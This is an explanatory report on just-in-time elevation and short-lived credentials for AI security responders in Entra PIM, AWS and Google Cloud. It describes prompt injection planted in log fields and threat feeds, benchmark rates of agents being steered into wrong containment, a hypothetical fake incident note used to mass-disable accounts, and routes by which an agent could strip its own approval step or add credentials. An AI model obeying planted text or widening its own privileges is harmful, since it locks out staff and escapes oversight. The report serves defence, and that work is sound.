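# Just-in-time elevation and short-lived credentials for automated security responders

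## What do just-in-time elevation and short-lived credentials do, and why would a security agent need them?

Just-in-time elevation grants a powerful permission only when a task needs it, and only for a limited time. Short-lived credentials are digital passes that expire minutes or hours after they are issued. Organisations adopted both to protect the accounts of human administrators, the staff who create users, reset passwords and change security settings. AI agents now do some of that work, reading security alerts and shutting down accounts or computers without waiting for a person. These agents hold powers much like an administrator's, and some of what they read comes from attackers. Controls designed for people may also limit the damage an agent can do, depending on whether an attacker copies the agent's credentials or deceives the agent while it still holds them.

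### What an automated responder does

Every large organisation keeps logs of sign-ins, web requests, programs started and files opened. Detection software compares these logs with known patterns of attack and raises an alert when something matches. Analysts then read the alerts, most of which are noise. An automated responder is an AI agent that investigates alerts in their place and can also carry out response actions, which are changes that contain an incident. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built one whose language model picks from a fixed list of actions: block a network address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance.

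Two response actions matter most for what follows. Disabling an account stops its owner, and anyone who has stolen the owner's password, from signing in. Isolating a machine cuts its network connections, except those to the security software, so an intruder can no longer control it or move on to other machines. The agent takes either action by sending a request to another system, which checks the agent's permission and makes the change. For accounts, that system is the identity platform, such as Microsoft Entra, which keeps the list of users and decides who may sign in. For machines, it is a security product, such as Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, that runs a small program on each computer.

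Firms accept automation here because attacks move quickly. Microsoft (2026) described phishing activity that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes, while a comparable campaign a year earlier took about fourteen days. In 2023 Microsoft introduced "automatic attack disruption" in its Defender product, which can disable compromised accounts without waiting for a person, and it has since added automatic isolation of machines. Microsoft reports that in one incident at the direct-selling company QNET, Defender isolated an infected machine 128 seconds after the first detection, with no human action. Defender spent about 102 of those seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response, and the isolation command took 12. This is a vendor's account of a success, but it gives a fair idea of the speeds involved.

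Attack disruption correlates signals and then runs a set procedure. Newer products add agents that reason about the evidence in language. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) describes a system called Perception, in which some agents investigate and others take corrective action across a customer's systems. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four of the investigating agents left preview in November 2026. Microsoft promises "a human in control of every critical decision", so the extent of human control depends on which decisions count as critical.

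### Standing access, elevation and tokens

Most systems group permissions into roles and assign the roles to accounts. An account that holds its role all the time has standing access, meaning its privileges are active whether or not anyone is using them. This is convenient, but anyone who gets into the account immediately has all of its privileges.

Under just-in-time elevation, an administrator's account has no special privileges by default. When a task requires them, the administrator asks to activate a role, often giving a reason and sometimes waiting for a colleague's approval. The privileges last for a set period, called the elevation window, and then expire automatically. If an administrator needs a role for one hour a week, standing access keeps its privileges active for all 168 hours, while elevation keeps them active for one. An attacker who takes over the account during the other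 167 hours has to request the privileges, and other people may notice the request.

Just-in-time elevation is less useful for an agent that works around the clock. If alerts arrive all day, the agent may need its role nearly all day, and a long series of short access windows starts to resemble standing access.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A program that sends hundreds of requests cannot log in again for each one, so it proves its identity once to the identity platform, using a stored secret or a cryptographic key. The platform returns an access token, a signed statement of who the program is, what it may do and when the statement expires. The program attaches the token to every request, and the receiving service checks the signature, permissions and expiry time before it acts. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds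 them. A thief who copies one with 40 minutes left can use it only for those 40 minutes. A stricter kind, the certificate-bound token, works only for a caller that can also prove it holds a particular private key.

Elevation controls when an account has a privilege, and expiry controls how long a credential for that privilege stays valid. For human administrators, the reasoning behind both was much the same. People lose passwords to phishing, leave sessions open and keep roles long after they have changed jobs. Limiting how long a privilege or token is active limits how long any of those lapses is dangerous. This reasoning assumes that the rightful holder is trustworthy and that the danger comes from someone else obtaining the credential.

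### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave a name to the case in which that assumption fails. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a commercial computing service whose customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operators had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer typed the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

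Hardy argued that the failure, which involved no stolen credential, happened because the compiler had authority from both the operators and the customer and could not keep the two apart. It should have used the operators' authority to write its statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. A program that misuses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Hardy proposed replacing file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A customer could then have given the compiler only files that the customer already had the right to change.

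*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. An agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for the specific action it is about to take. The compiler received the customer's input in a separate slot, but a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is to analyse as one stretch of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. A prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness by posing as an instruction.

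Planting such text in a log is easy. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list the log fields that an outsider can fill in: the address a visitor requests, the content of the request, the domain names a machine looks up, the username entered in a failed sign-in, and the "user agent", a line in which a browser identifies itself. A good logging system copies these strings exactly, so, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes, every program that later reads the log receives the attacker's words.

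*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes by which an attacker's planted text can reach the model. In the first, the attacker sends a web request with the text in the user-agent line. The web server logs it, and a central system collects the entry along with thousands of others. If a detection rule matches, that system raises an alert and passes it, planted text included, into the model's input. The attacker needs no account at the firm and no access to the agent. The second route is through public threat feeds, the shared lists of suspicious addresses that security tools consult. The text can sit in the description of an address until an unrelated alert causes the system to look that address up.

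### How often planted text works on a security agent

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, tested this on agents that could take response actions. The test environment simulates an intrusion that starts with a phishing email, proceeds to stolen passwords and other machines, and ends with an attempt to steal data. A second language model plays the attacker within fixed rules. The defending agent can query logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, reset a user and block a domain. It gets at most 15 steps, and the intrusion advances while it works. Barnes injected text into the evidence at three levels of sophistication and ran four models through 40 simulated incidents each.

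| Model | Obvious commands | Text fitted to the context | Complex or multilingual text | Incidents with at least one wrong containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% | 7% | 82.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 | 7% | 15% | 5% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 5% | 15% | 10% | 65% |

The three middle columns show how often injected text steered the agent. Barnes counted a success whenever the agent called a tool with a detail, such as a machine name, that appeared only in the injected text. This measure is fairly blunt, because it would count a log query about a planted name but miss cases where the text steered the agent towards a machine that genuine evidence also mentioned. Still, a success rate of 15 to 25% for well-fitted text is high when an attacker can try again with almost no effort.

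The last column may be more worrying. Every model found the real threat when it acted, but each also contained things it should have left alone. The models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38 to 54% of containment actions. Even added together, a model's three injection rates explain at most half of its incidents with a wrong containment, so much of the harm came from haste. On average, GPT-5.2 took its first containment action at about the fourth step, and Sonnet 4.5 at about the eleventh. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the figures are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how large it is now.

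Tests on similar kinds of agent also found that plausible text worked better than crude commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs given to software-debugging agents and ran 160 trials on each of eight models. The share of trials in which a model ran the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o resisted an entry marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials but obeyed one citing an invented company procedure in all five. Pandey and Bhujang tested the opposite aim, hiding an attack, on an older model (gpt-4o-mini) that had no response tools. Telling the model to ignore its instructions never worked when it was labelling log entries as harmless or malicious, but worked in up to 15% of cases when it was writing a summary. When the model had no defences, a false claim to be the security administrator led it to label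 68% of malicious entries harmless.

An attacker can also stage false evidence instead of planting instructions. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who deliberately trigger a firm's automated containment so that it disables the firm's own access. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Enriquez tested this by building a small network with 18 accounts and imitating an intruder's behaviour across several of them. Defender's attack disruption feature disabled all 18, including the domain administrator account, which controls the others. The feature responded to that kind of evidence as its designers intended. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but it advises customers to keep the feature on and exclude particular accounts where necessary.

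An AI assistant can misjudge an alert even when no attacker has misled it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant in a working security centre that read an alert linking, as background documentation, to a page about a known piece of malware. The assistant reported that the malware was on the machine, although nothing tied it to that machine and the assistant's own draft recorded no matching activity there. A human analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

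### Theft and manipulation

A hypothetical firm has 2,000 accounts and an automated security agent that can disable any account and isolate any machine. An alert arrives about repeated failed sign-ins at the firm's public web portal, and the agent fetches the log entries behind it. In one entry, the user-agent line, which the caller's own software fills in, contains a fake incident note. In it, the attacker claims that the response team has confirmed that intruders hold the passwords to a long list of accounts, and that procedure requires disabling those accounts at once. The attacker worked out the account names from the firm's public email addresses, and none of the accounts is compromised. If the agent acts on the note, it will lock out the firm's own staff, perhaps including the administrators who would have to undo the damage.

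An attacker could get the same result by breaking into the server on which the agent runs, copying the agent's access token and sending the requests to disable accounts from another computer. Short token lifetimes help because the stolen copy soon expires, and the thief cannot renew it without the agent's underlying secret. Binding the token to a key also helps if the key stays on the server. If the role is inactive at the time of the theft, the token may not allow the thief to disable accounts.

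With the planted log entry, the agent itself sends the request to the identity platform, from the right machine, under the right identity and with a fresh token, so a check on the caller finds nothing wrong. If the token expires halfway down the list, the agent's software routinely obtains another. If the agent has to activate a role first, it can ask for activation and give a reason, which will come from the attacker's text, that many accounts are compromised and need urgent containment. A human approver would see the same request in a real emergency. The end of the elevation window does stop a manipulated agent if the agent cannot open the next window by itself, but the damage depends on how many of the 2,000 accounts it has disabled by then.

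## Can an agent activate a privileged role as a human administrator does?

An agent can open its own elevation window only if the identity platform accepts requests from agents. In Microsoft Entra, Privileged Identity Management (PIM) handles such requests. Microsoft designed PIM for people and still ruled out eligible assignments for applications in May 2026. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends PIM to AI agents, so an agent can now request a role. How much protection this gives depends on how effective PIM's checks are when a program makes the request, and on which roles Microsoft lets agents hold.

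### How a person activates a role

PIM covers Entra roles, which govern users and directory settings, and Azure roles, which govern cloud resources such as servers and databases. The steps are much the same for both. If an analyst occasionally has to disable a compromised account, the firm can make the analyst eligible for User Administrator, a role that can disable most accounts. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* (role-based access control), an eligible assignment carries the same access as a permanent one, but its holder has to activate it first. The firm can leave the eligibility open-ended or give it start and end dates.

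To disable an account, an analyst opens a list of eligible roles, picks one and asks to activate it. Microsoft also lets the analyst limit the request to particular resources and choose a later start. An agent can fill in and send the same request through Microsoft Graph, the interface that software uses to reach Microsoft's cloud services. In Microsoft's example, the request is a short message containing the role, a reason and a duration of five hours.

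The analyst must next pass multifactor authentication, which means proving their identity by a second method, such as approving a prompt on a phone. This helps because a thief who has the password usually doesn't have the phone. But Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* warns that PIM may not prompt an analyst who passed such a check earlier in the session. A firm can require a fresh check at every activation through Conditional Access, the Entra feature that sets conditions on sign-ins. Even then, one check covers any other role the analyst activates in the next ten minutes. An agent has no phone, and if a second secret were stored on its server, whoever stole the first would probably get it too.

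The analyst then types a reason. The firm may also require a support ticket number, but PIM does not check it against any ticketing system. For a person, the reason works mostly as a record. The analyst knows while typing it that a colleague may later ask what they were doing. A language model can write a fluent reason whatever the facts are, and it does not risk losing a job if the reason is false.

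If the role requires approval, PIM emails the approvers. If none of them responds within 24 hours, a limit customers can't change, the analyst has to submit a new request. *Cross-tenant group sync, Account Discovery, and automatic passkey campaign updates* (2026), a weekly digest of changes to Microsoft's documentation, confirms that the same deadline applies to Azure roles. The first approver to respond decides the request. Nobody can approve their own request, and service principals can't approve any. Approvers don't need a privileged role, and Microsoft recommends naming at least two.

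Approvers have up to 24 hours to answer, and one who is at a desk may do so within a minute. But PIM doesn't require them to answer quickly, and Defender isolated the machine at QNET in about two minutes. An automated responder that detects an intruder at three in the morning may have to wait until the approvers wake up. A late approval may also activate the role after the incident has ended.

Once someone approves the request, PIM adds an active assignment to the analyst's account within seconds. The firm sets a maximum duration for each role, from 1 to 24 hours. When the time runs out, PIM removes the assignment within seconds, although some applications cache the old authorization for a while. The analyst can give up the role early, but not in the first five minutes. A program can request the role again immediately, so expiry does little to limit its access unless some check can refuse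 the renewal.

### Why Microsoft kept applications out

In May 2026, firms could make users eligible for Azure roles but could not do the same for applications, service principals or managed identities because, in Microsoft's words, "they can't perform the activation steps".

That reason fits some of the steps better than others. An application signs in with a stored secret, a certificate or a key that Azure keeps for it, so it can't approve a prompt on a phone. But it can send the request, supply a reason and wait for a person to approve. Firms also choose which checks a role requires, and they can require approval without a multifactor check. Microsoft built the process for a person at a screen and did not offer a version for software. The rule therefore looks more like a design choice than a technical necessity.

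Under the rule, a firm could give an automated responder only active role assignments. These meant standing access unless the firm set an end date or used an access package, a bundle of access rights that Entra can grant for a limited period. A firm might have required its human administrators to activate every role but exempted the responder, its fastest-acting account.

### The November 2026 preview

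By April 2026, administrators assigning an Entra role through PIM could already select agent identities, the accounts that Entra provides for AI agents. Being assigned a role does not necessarily let an agent activate it, however, and only the November preview clearly offered activation.

*PIM for AI agents* (Chaudhary, 2026) is an account of the feature from an engineer who worked on it. The firm converts an agent's standing permissions into just-in-time access, which the agent requests when it needs it. The firm's own checks determine whether PIM grants the request automatically or sends it to a person. Chaudhary's examples are checks for a valid ticket number and a valid source code commit (a recorded change to a program). Microsoft calls the mechanism a custom extension and moved it from preview to general availability in its December update (Microsoft, 2026).

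Chaudhary links to Microsoft's instructions for assigning Azure resource roles, the roles that the old rule covered, so the rule no longer holds for AI agents. It probably still holds for ordinary service principals and managed identities, because both Chaudhary and Microsoft describe the change as one for AI agents. Many firms built their automation before agent identities existed, and a responder that signs in as an ordinary application would have to move to an agent identity before it could use the preview.

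The firm has replaced the phone prompt with a ticket check, which software can pass and which improves on a ticket field that nobody verifies. The check should help against a thief who has copied the agent's credentials, because the thief also needs a ticket that is open in the firm's system. It helps much less against a manipulated agent. In the attack through a planted log entry, the failed sign-ins really happened and raised an alert, so the firm would have a genuine ticket for them. A stricter check could compare the accounts named in the ticket with those the agent wants to disable, but it would fail if an earlier program had copied the attacker's list into the ticket.

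Two related features have similar strengths and weaknesses. "PIM-only mode" prevents anyone from creating a standing assignment, so a hurried team can't give the agent a permanent role to get it working. "Intent-based activation" picks the role with the fewest privileges needed for the task. This is sensible if the task is legitimate, but if a manipulated agent describes the attacker's task as its own, the feature will pick the smallest role that permits the attack.

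### Which roles an agent may hold

An agent can activate only a role that Microsoft allows it to hold. Entra Agent ID, the system that provides agent identities, sets these limits. According to Compass Security (2026), a security-testing firm, each agent starts from a blueprint, a template that also stores the credentials. One or more agent identities can be created from the blueprint, and these hold the permissions. To reach a service, the blueprint signs in with its credential and obtains a token for one agent identity. That identity exchanges the token for an access token that the service will accept. Because many agents can share a blueprint, a thief who steals its credential may be able to act as all of them. Each agent should also have a sponsor, a person whom Microsoft makes accountable for the agent's purpose and access.

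Microsoft limits the roles agents can hold because, it says, many powerful functions in Entra "assume a human administrator with careful intent". Agents cannot hold custom roles or join groups that carry roles, but they can hold more than 80 built-in roles. Microsoft also blocks certain Graph permissions, which programs can hold without a role. To test the limits, Compass Security tried to assign agents 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944.

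| Role or permission | What it is for | Can an agent hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security Reader | Reading alerts and security reports | Yes (Microsoft's list, June 2026) |
| Security Operator | Handling alerts and responding to them | Not on the list |
| Security Administrator | Changing security settings as well | Not on the list |
| User Administrator | Managing and disabling accounts | No, Microsoft bars it by name |
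| User.ReadWrite.All (Graph) | Full control of all user accounts | No, Microsoft bars it by name |
| Exchange Administrator | Running the firm's email system | Yes (Microsoft's list, June 2026) |
| AI Administrator | Managing AI services, including agents | Yes (Microsoft's list, June 2026) |
| Owner (Azure) | Full control of a cloud resource | Yes (Compass Security's tests) |

An agent that only investigates can work within these limits, since Security Reader lets it see what an analyst sees. An agent that is supposed to respond is more restricted because it can't hold the role designed for handling alerts, and Microsoft blocks both the obvious role and the obvious permission for disabling accounts. Isolating a machine differs because it also depends on permissions within Defender. A narrower permission may sometimes be enough, since Microsoft blocks Graph permissions one at a time. Microsoft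 also expects the lists to change.

The published list can differ from what Entra enforces. Compass Security found that Entra accepted Security Reader for agents when Microsoft's list omitted it, and proposed a correction. The June copy includes the role. Security Operator's absence from the list is therefore good evidence that agents can't hold it, but a firm that depends on the answer should test it.

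Where these limits apply, neither a thief with the agent's token nor an attacker who has misled the agent can use a privilege that Entra doesn't allow the account to hold. This protection doesn't depend on an approver spotting the attack or on how persuasive the planted text is. In this respect, barring a role is stronger than requiring activation, which anyone with a plausible request can pass.

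But the limits have large gaps. Compass Security saw no restrictions on Azure roles. The omission of Owner is serious because Microsoft lets the owner of an Azure resource change the resource's PIM settings, including whether activation requires approval. An agent that activates Owner for an hour could remove the approval step from its next request.

The AI Administrator role has a similar flaw. In Compass Security's tests, its holders could add credentials to agent blueprints, and Microsoft allows agents to hold the role. An agent with this role could presumably give itself, or an attacker, a way to sign in as other agents. Compass Security also counted six dangerous Graph permissions among those that Entra allowed. With one of them, the testers gave an ordinary account the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra, with no end date. An agent with that permission can assign roles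 directly, so it doesn't need to activate one.

A firm can also easily avoid these limits, which apply to agent identities, by registering its agent as an ordinary application. Microsoft warns that switching off agent identities altogether may push teams towards application accounts that are harder to see. The role limits could have the same effect. If a team buys a responder to disable accounts and finds that its agent identity isn't allowed to do so, it may well use an application that has permission instead.

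### Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services

Other large cloud platforms accept requests from software more readily. In Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, an administrator creates an entitlement that specifies who may request certain roles, for how long, and whether someone must approve the request. The requesters can include service accounts, which are Google's accounts for programs. A responder on Google Cloud can therefore wait until an alert arrives to request its role, with or without human approval.

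In Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast, a program normally "assumes" a role by calling a token service, which returns credentials that expire after an hour by default and twelve hours at most. The program can do this whenever the role's policy permits it, without giving a reason or waiting for approval, so it has a standing ability to obtain short-lived credentials. AWS also publishes a tool for temporary elevated access that adds requests and approvals. The tool is meant for staff who sign in through their employer's workforce directory, so an agent cannot use it to request elevation under its own identity.

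A non-human identity can thus obtain temporary privileges on AWS, Google and Microsoft, at least in preview on Microsoft's platform. Google and Microsoft let a firm add a check before the privileges are granted. AWS makes no further check once the role's policy allows an agent in, even if the agent has been stolen or deceived.

### Whose identity shipped agents use

Microsoft distinguishes three patterns for agents. An assistive agent acts on behalf of a signed-in person, an autonomous agent uses its own identity, and an "agent user" has a separate account that resembles an employee's. The pattern determines whose privileges the agent has and whose name appears in the logs.

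When a customer turns on Microsoft's Access Review Agent, Entra creates a unique agent identity for it (*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, 2025). The agent uses that identity to scan the customer's systems. It helps staff decide who should keep their access, so it is closer to an investigator than to a responder.

Azure SRE Agent can change more. It is a tool for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, and does for outages roughly what an automated security responder does for attacks. It runs under a managed identity, which Microsoft always gives four roles. Three allow reading, and the fourth, Monitoring Contributor, lets the agent acknowledge and close alerts throughout a subscription, the unit in which Azure groups and bills a customer's resources. If the customer chooses the "Privileged" level, the agent also receives roles that let it alter the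 kinds of resource it finds. All of this is standing access. Even the lower level would interest an attacker, because the agent can be tricked into closing a genuine alert.

Microsoft has avoided part of the problem in its Identity Risk Reduction Agent, a preview within the Perception system. The agent looks for gaps in a firm's sign-in policies and recommends changes. According to Microsoft, an administrator must approve them before Perception makes any change, and new policies start in a mode that only reports what they would have done. This approval covers a particular change, whereas a PIM approval opens a role for hours and lets the holder decide how to use it. Sign-in policies can wait for an administrator to read a recommendation, but an intruder can keep moving between machines while a responder waits for approval.

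### When an agent works under a person's account

Some agents use a person's privileges. An assistive agent does so through delegated permissions, which let it act for a signed-in user within limits that the user or an administrator has accepted. In Microsoft's example, an agent that schedules meetings for an employee called Alice can manage only Alice's calendar, because it can't exceed her own access. Other agents run inside the person's session, for example by operating a browser in which the person has already signed in.

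Alice's access can change, though. When she activates a role, PIM attaches it to her account rather than to the browser window she used. Microsoft warns that after activation a person can use the role from another session, device or location. The second device need not meet the security conditions required of the first. An agent signed in to the same account can use the role too.

Suppose the analyst from the earlier example activates User Administrator at 2:00 p.m., for four hours, to disable one account. An assistant has been working in the analyst's session since the morning. At 2:20 it reads a log entry containing a false incident note and a list of accounts to disable, and it tries to disable them. Its requests would have failed before the activation, but they succeed because the role is now active, and the logs attribute them to the analyst. The analyst passed the multifactor check,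 gave an honest reason and got a colleague's approval, but only to disable the one account.

Agent ID offers some protection here if the assistant has an agent identity and acts through delegated permissions. Microsoft blocks agents from receiving the permission to use the directory with all of the signed-in user's access, and the permission to fully control user accounts. An assistant that uses the person's session has no agent identity for Entra to apply those limits to.

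Such an assistant could also send its own activation request. If the analyst has already passed a multifactor check in that session, PIM may not require another, and the request will look like the analyst's. Microsoft doesn't let service principals approve requests, but an agent running in an approver's session appears to PIM as the approver, so it could approve a request made by a colleague or by another agent.

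Running a responder this way is also unreliable. It has elevated privileges only while a person's role is active, so at three in the morning, when nobody has activated a role, it can investigate but not respond. Leaving the role permanently active would fix this, but it would restore standing access on an account that the person also uses for email.

A firm that still wants an agent to work under a person's account can make it harder for the agent to use that person's role activation. It can require the person to authenticate again for each activation with something they have to touch, such as a hardware security key, which makes it difficult for an agent to activate a role alone. It can also require everyone eligible for the role to use a managed device at all times, which keeps out an agent that signs in from elsewhere. Microsoft suggests this rule to stop people activating a role on one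 device and using it on another. However, an agent on the person's own managed laptop passes the device rule, and once the person has touched the key, the agent has the role for as long as the person does.

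## How else can an agent be given privileges for a limited time?

A firm can limit how long an agent has privileges without letting the agent activate a role. Another system can assign the role and set when it ends, or the agent's sponsor can request an access package that expires. On a cloud platform, the agent can use its everyday identity to obtain temporary credentials. A firm that wants tighter limits can run a separate service that issues a token for each task. These methods allow very different durations, but how well they protect the firm depends mostly on who decides whether the agent gets the privilege.

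### When another system assigns the role

PIM lets an administrator give an agent identity an active assignment with an end time. In Microsoft's instructions, the administrator picks a role, selects the agent identity, chooses "Active" and enters the start and end times. The agent can then use the role without doing anything first, and PIM removes the role when the time is up. Software can make the same assignment through Microsoft Graph. Microsoft's sample request assigns Exchange Recipient Administrator, a role that agents may hold, for three hours. In the sample reply, PIM completes the assignment in under two seconds.

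For an automated responder, the workflow that handles alerts would probably assign the role. If a detection rule raises a serious alert at 3:00 a.m., the workflow gives the agent its role until 3:30, starts the agent and passes it the alert. The agent loses the role at 3:30 whether or not it has finished. Nobody has to wake an approver, and someone who stole the agent's credentials between alerts would have an account with no role.

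Limiting when the role is active does not prevent an attacker from manipulating the agent through a planted log entry. The attacker's own web requests raise the alert, which both opens the elevation window and carries the attacker's text to the agent. The role is therefore active exactly when the agent reads the text.

PIM doesn't accept an assignment shorter than five minutes, and nobody can remove one during its first five minutes. Microsoft's *Assign eligibility for a group in Privileged Identity Management* lists the same two limits for group membership. Defender's isolation command at QNET took 12 seconds, so PIM's shortest assignment lasts 25 times as long as that command. Microsoft also lets the firm set a maximum duration for time-bound assignments and decide whether to allow permanent ones.

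### Access packages

An access package takes more preparation. An administrator chooses what it contains, which for an agent can include group memberships, Entra roles and permissions to use particular services. Only a Global Administrator can add the roles and permissions, and Microsoft must allow agents to hold the roles. The administrator then decides who may request the package, whether a request needs one, two or three stages of approval, and how long the access lasts.

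Microsoft describes three ways for an agent to get an access package. The agent can request it, its sponsor can request it on the agent's behalf, or an administrator can assign it directly. Microsoft's *Request access package on-behalf-of other identities* explains how the sponsor or the agent's owner opens a web portal, finds the package and selects the agent. Once the approvers accept, the agent has access until the end date.

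As that date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the package's rules allow one. The extension may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses its access. This is a sensible default because firms often forget about software accounts and leave their privileges in place for years.

Ordinary service principals can also request packages if the administrator adds a policy for them. This matters for responders that still sign in as ordinary applications, since the PIM preview probably doesn't cover them.

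Access package durations suit projects better than incidents. According to Microsoft's *Change lifecycle settings for an access package in entitlement management*, access can last for a number of hours, for up to 3,660 days (about ten years), until a fixed date, or indefinitely. Users who may extend their access get reminder emails 14 days and one day before it ends, which suggests that Microsoft had weeks or months in mind. A firm could have its responder request a four-hour package during each incident, but the responder would have to wait for approvers while the intruder carried on. A three-month package for an agent on trial makes more sense. Shortening the duration in a package's policy doesn't shorten access that someone has already approved.

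### Temporary credentials in the cloud

An administrator who creates a role in AWS writes a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, and a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do. When the agent needs the role, it uses its everyday credentials to call the token service, giving the role's identifier, a session name and, optionally, a duration. The service checks the trust policy and returns temporary keys and a session token.

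AWS's *AssumeRole* sets the minimum session duration at 15 minutes. The administrator chooses each role's maximum, between one and twelve hours. If the agent uses one assumed role to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining, the limit drops to one hour. AWS also logs the session name, so a firm that includes the alert number in it can later trace each action to that alert.

The request can include a session policy, which limits the session to permissions that appear in both the role and the policy. If a role can isolate any of the firm's servers, a session policy can limit one set of credentials to the server in the current alert. A session policy can never add permissions, so it is safe to let a fairly simple program write one. The policy does little good if the agent writes its own, because a manipulated agent can leave it out.

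Google Cloud also issues short-lived tokens to its service accounts and recommends them over long-lived keys. The caller sets the duration in seconds, up to a maximum of one hour, which a firm can raise to twelve.

### An elevation broker

An elevation broker is a separate service that decides on requests for privilege and issues the temporary grant. It usually relies on token exchange, in which a program presents one token and receives another with different permissions. For an automated responder, the exchange could work like this:

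1. The agent signs in with its lasting identity and gets a token that lets it read alerts and contact the broker.
2. It sends the broker this token, the number of the alert and the action it wants to take, such as isolating a particular laptop.
3. The broker checks the token, looks up the alert in the detection system for itself, and compares the request with the firm's rules.
4. If the request passes, the broker returns a new token that covers this action on this laptop for a few minutes.
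5. The agent sends the new token to the security product with its isolation request.

Unless the broker binds the new token to a key, anyone who copies it can use it. But the copy works for only a few minutes and can only isolate one laptop, so a thief can do much less with it than with a copy of the agent's usual token in a firm with standing access.

Firms can use HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets store, as a broker for cloud credentials instead of building all of this themselves. In HashiCorp's *Google Cloud secrets engine*, users sign in to Vault through the firm's central identity service, and Vault creates a Google Cloud key for them. Vault ties each key to a lease and revokes the key when the lease ends. On AWS, a broker could assume the response role with a session policy for the machine in question, then pass the resulting credentials to the agent.

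A broker can't give a token a narrower scope than the receiving service supports. If a security product's only permission is to isolate any machine, the broker can't issue a token that works for just one laptop. To limit the agent to that laptop, the broker would have to send the isolation request itself and never give the agent a token.

This second arrangement could also help with disabling accounts. Microsoft's January 2026 list of permissions that agents can't have includes even the narrow Graph permission to enable and disable accounts. A broker that runs as an ordinary application could hold that permission and disable an account at the agent's request. But the firm would be working around a Microsoft safety restriction, and the broker's rules would have to replace it.

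| Method | Shortest grant | Longest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Active role assignment in PIM | 5 minutes | The role's maximum, or permanent if the firm allows it |
| Group membership through PIM | 5 minutes | Permanent if the group's settings allow it |
| Access package | Set in hours | 3,660 days, or no end date |
| Assumed role in AWS | 15 minutes | 12 hours, or 1 hour with role chaining |
| Service account token in Google Cloud | Set in seconds | 1 hour, or 12 hours if the firm raises the limit |
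| Elevation broker | Depends on the platform behind it | Depends on the platform behind it |

### The bootstrap problem

Before a system gives an agent a temporary privilege, it has to know which agent is asking. The agent must therefore already have an identity and a credential to prove it. The bootstrap problem is that an agent can't obtain a temporary credential without something more lasting. An agent in AWS needs credentials before it can ask to assume a role. An agent in Entra depends on its blueprint, which holds a client secret, a certificate or a federated credential (an agreement to accept another system's tokens as proof of identity).

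The lasting credential is safer in some places than in others. With a managed identity, Azure keeps it, so a thief won't find a secret in a configuration file. But an intruder who controls the agent's server can usually still ask Azure for tokens. When a firm buys an agent from a vendor, the credential may be outside the firm's systems. Compass Security found that a blueprint can stay in the vendor's Entra directory while its agents work in the customer's. Anyone who gets hold of the credential at the vendor can then act as those agents inside the customer's systems.

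Since the firm can't do away with the lasting identity, it should give that identity as little authority as possible. In the broker example, the agent's everyday identity can only read alerts and send requests, and the authority to isolate a laptop exists only in the token that the broker issues. A thief who steals the everyday credential when no token is active can still read alerts, but can't isolate anything without getting a request past the broker. If the firm had used one application account with a permanent role, the thief could have isolated laptops immediately.

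Separating an agent's identity from its authority protects the firm only if a person or system actually decides whether to grant that authority. In Entra Agent ID, the blueprint holds the credential and the agent identities hold the permissions, but Compass Security found that a blueprint can always obtain tokens for its existing agent identities and create new ones. A new agent can also inherit permissions that an administrator granted for the whole blueprint, and these don't show up when someone looks at the agent identity alone. Someone who steals the blueprint's credential therefore gets the agents' authority without anyone's approval. An AWS role has the same weakness if its trust policy lets the agent assume it at any time.

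Separation alone doesn't stop a manipulated agent either, because the request still comes from the right agent. But it gives the firm a chance to refuse the request, and whether the firm refuses depends on who decides and on what basis.

### Letting the agent decide

The simplest approach is to let the agent choose which privileges to request. In AWS, an agent can choose among the roles that trust it and decide whether to narrow the session's permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, requesters can also limit a grant to the roles and resources they need. Both features work well if the requester asks for no more than the task requires.

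*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models avoid high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones are enough. The researchers built 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. For instance, a model answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. The low-privilege tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. Each model had up to five turns. The researchers counted a task against the model if it used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

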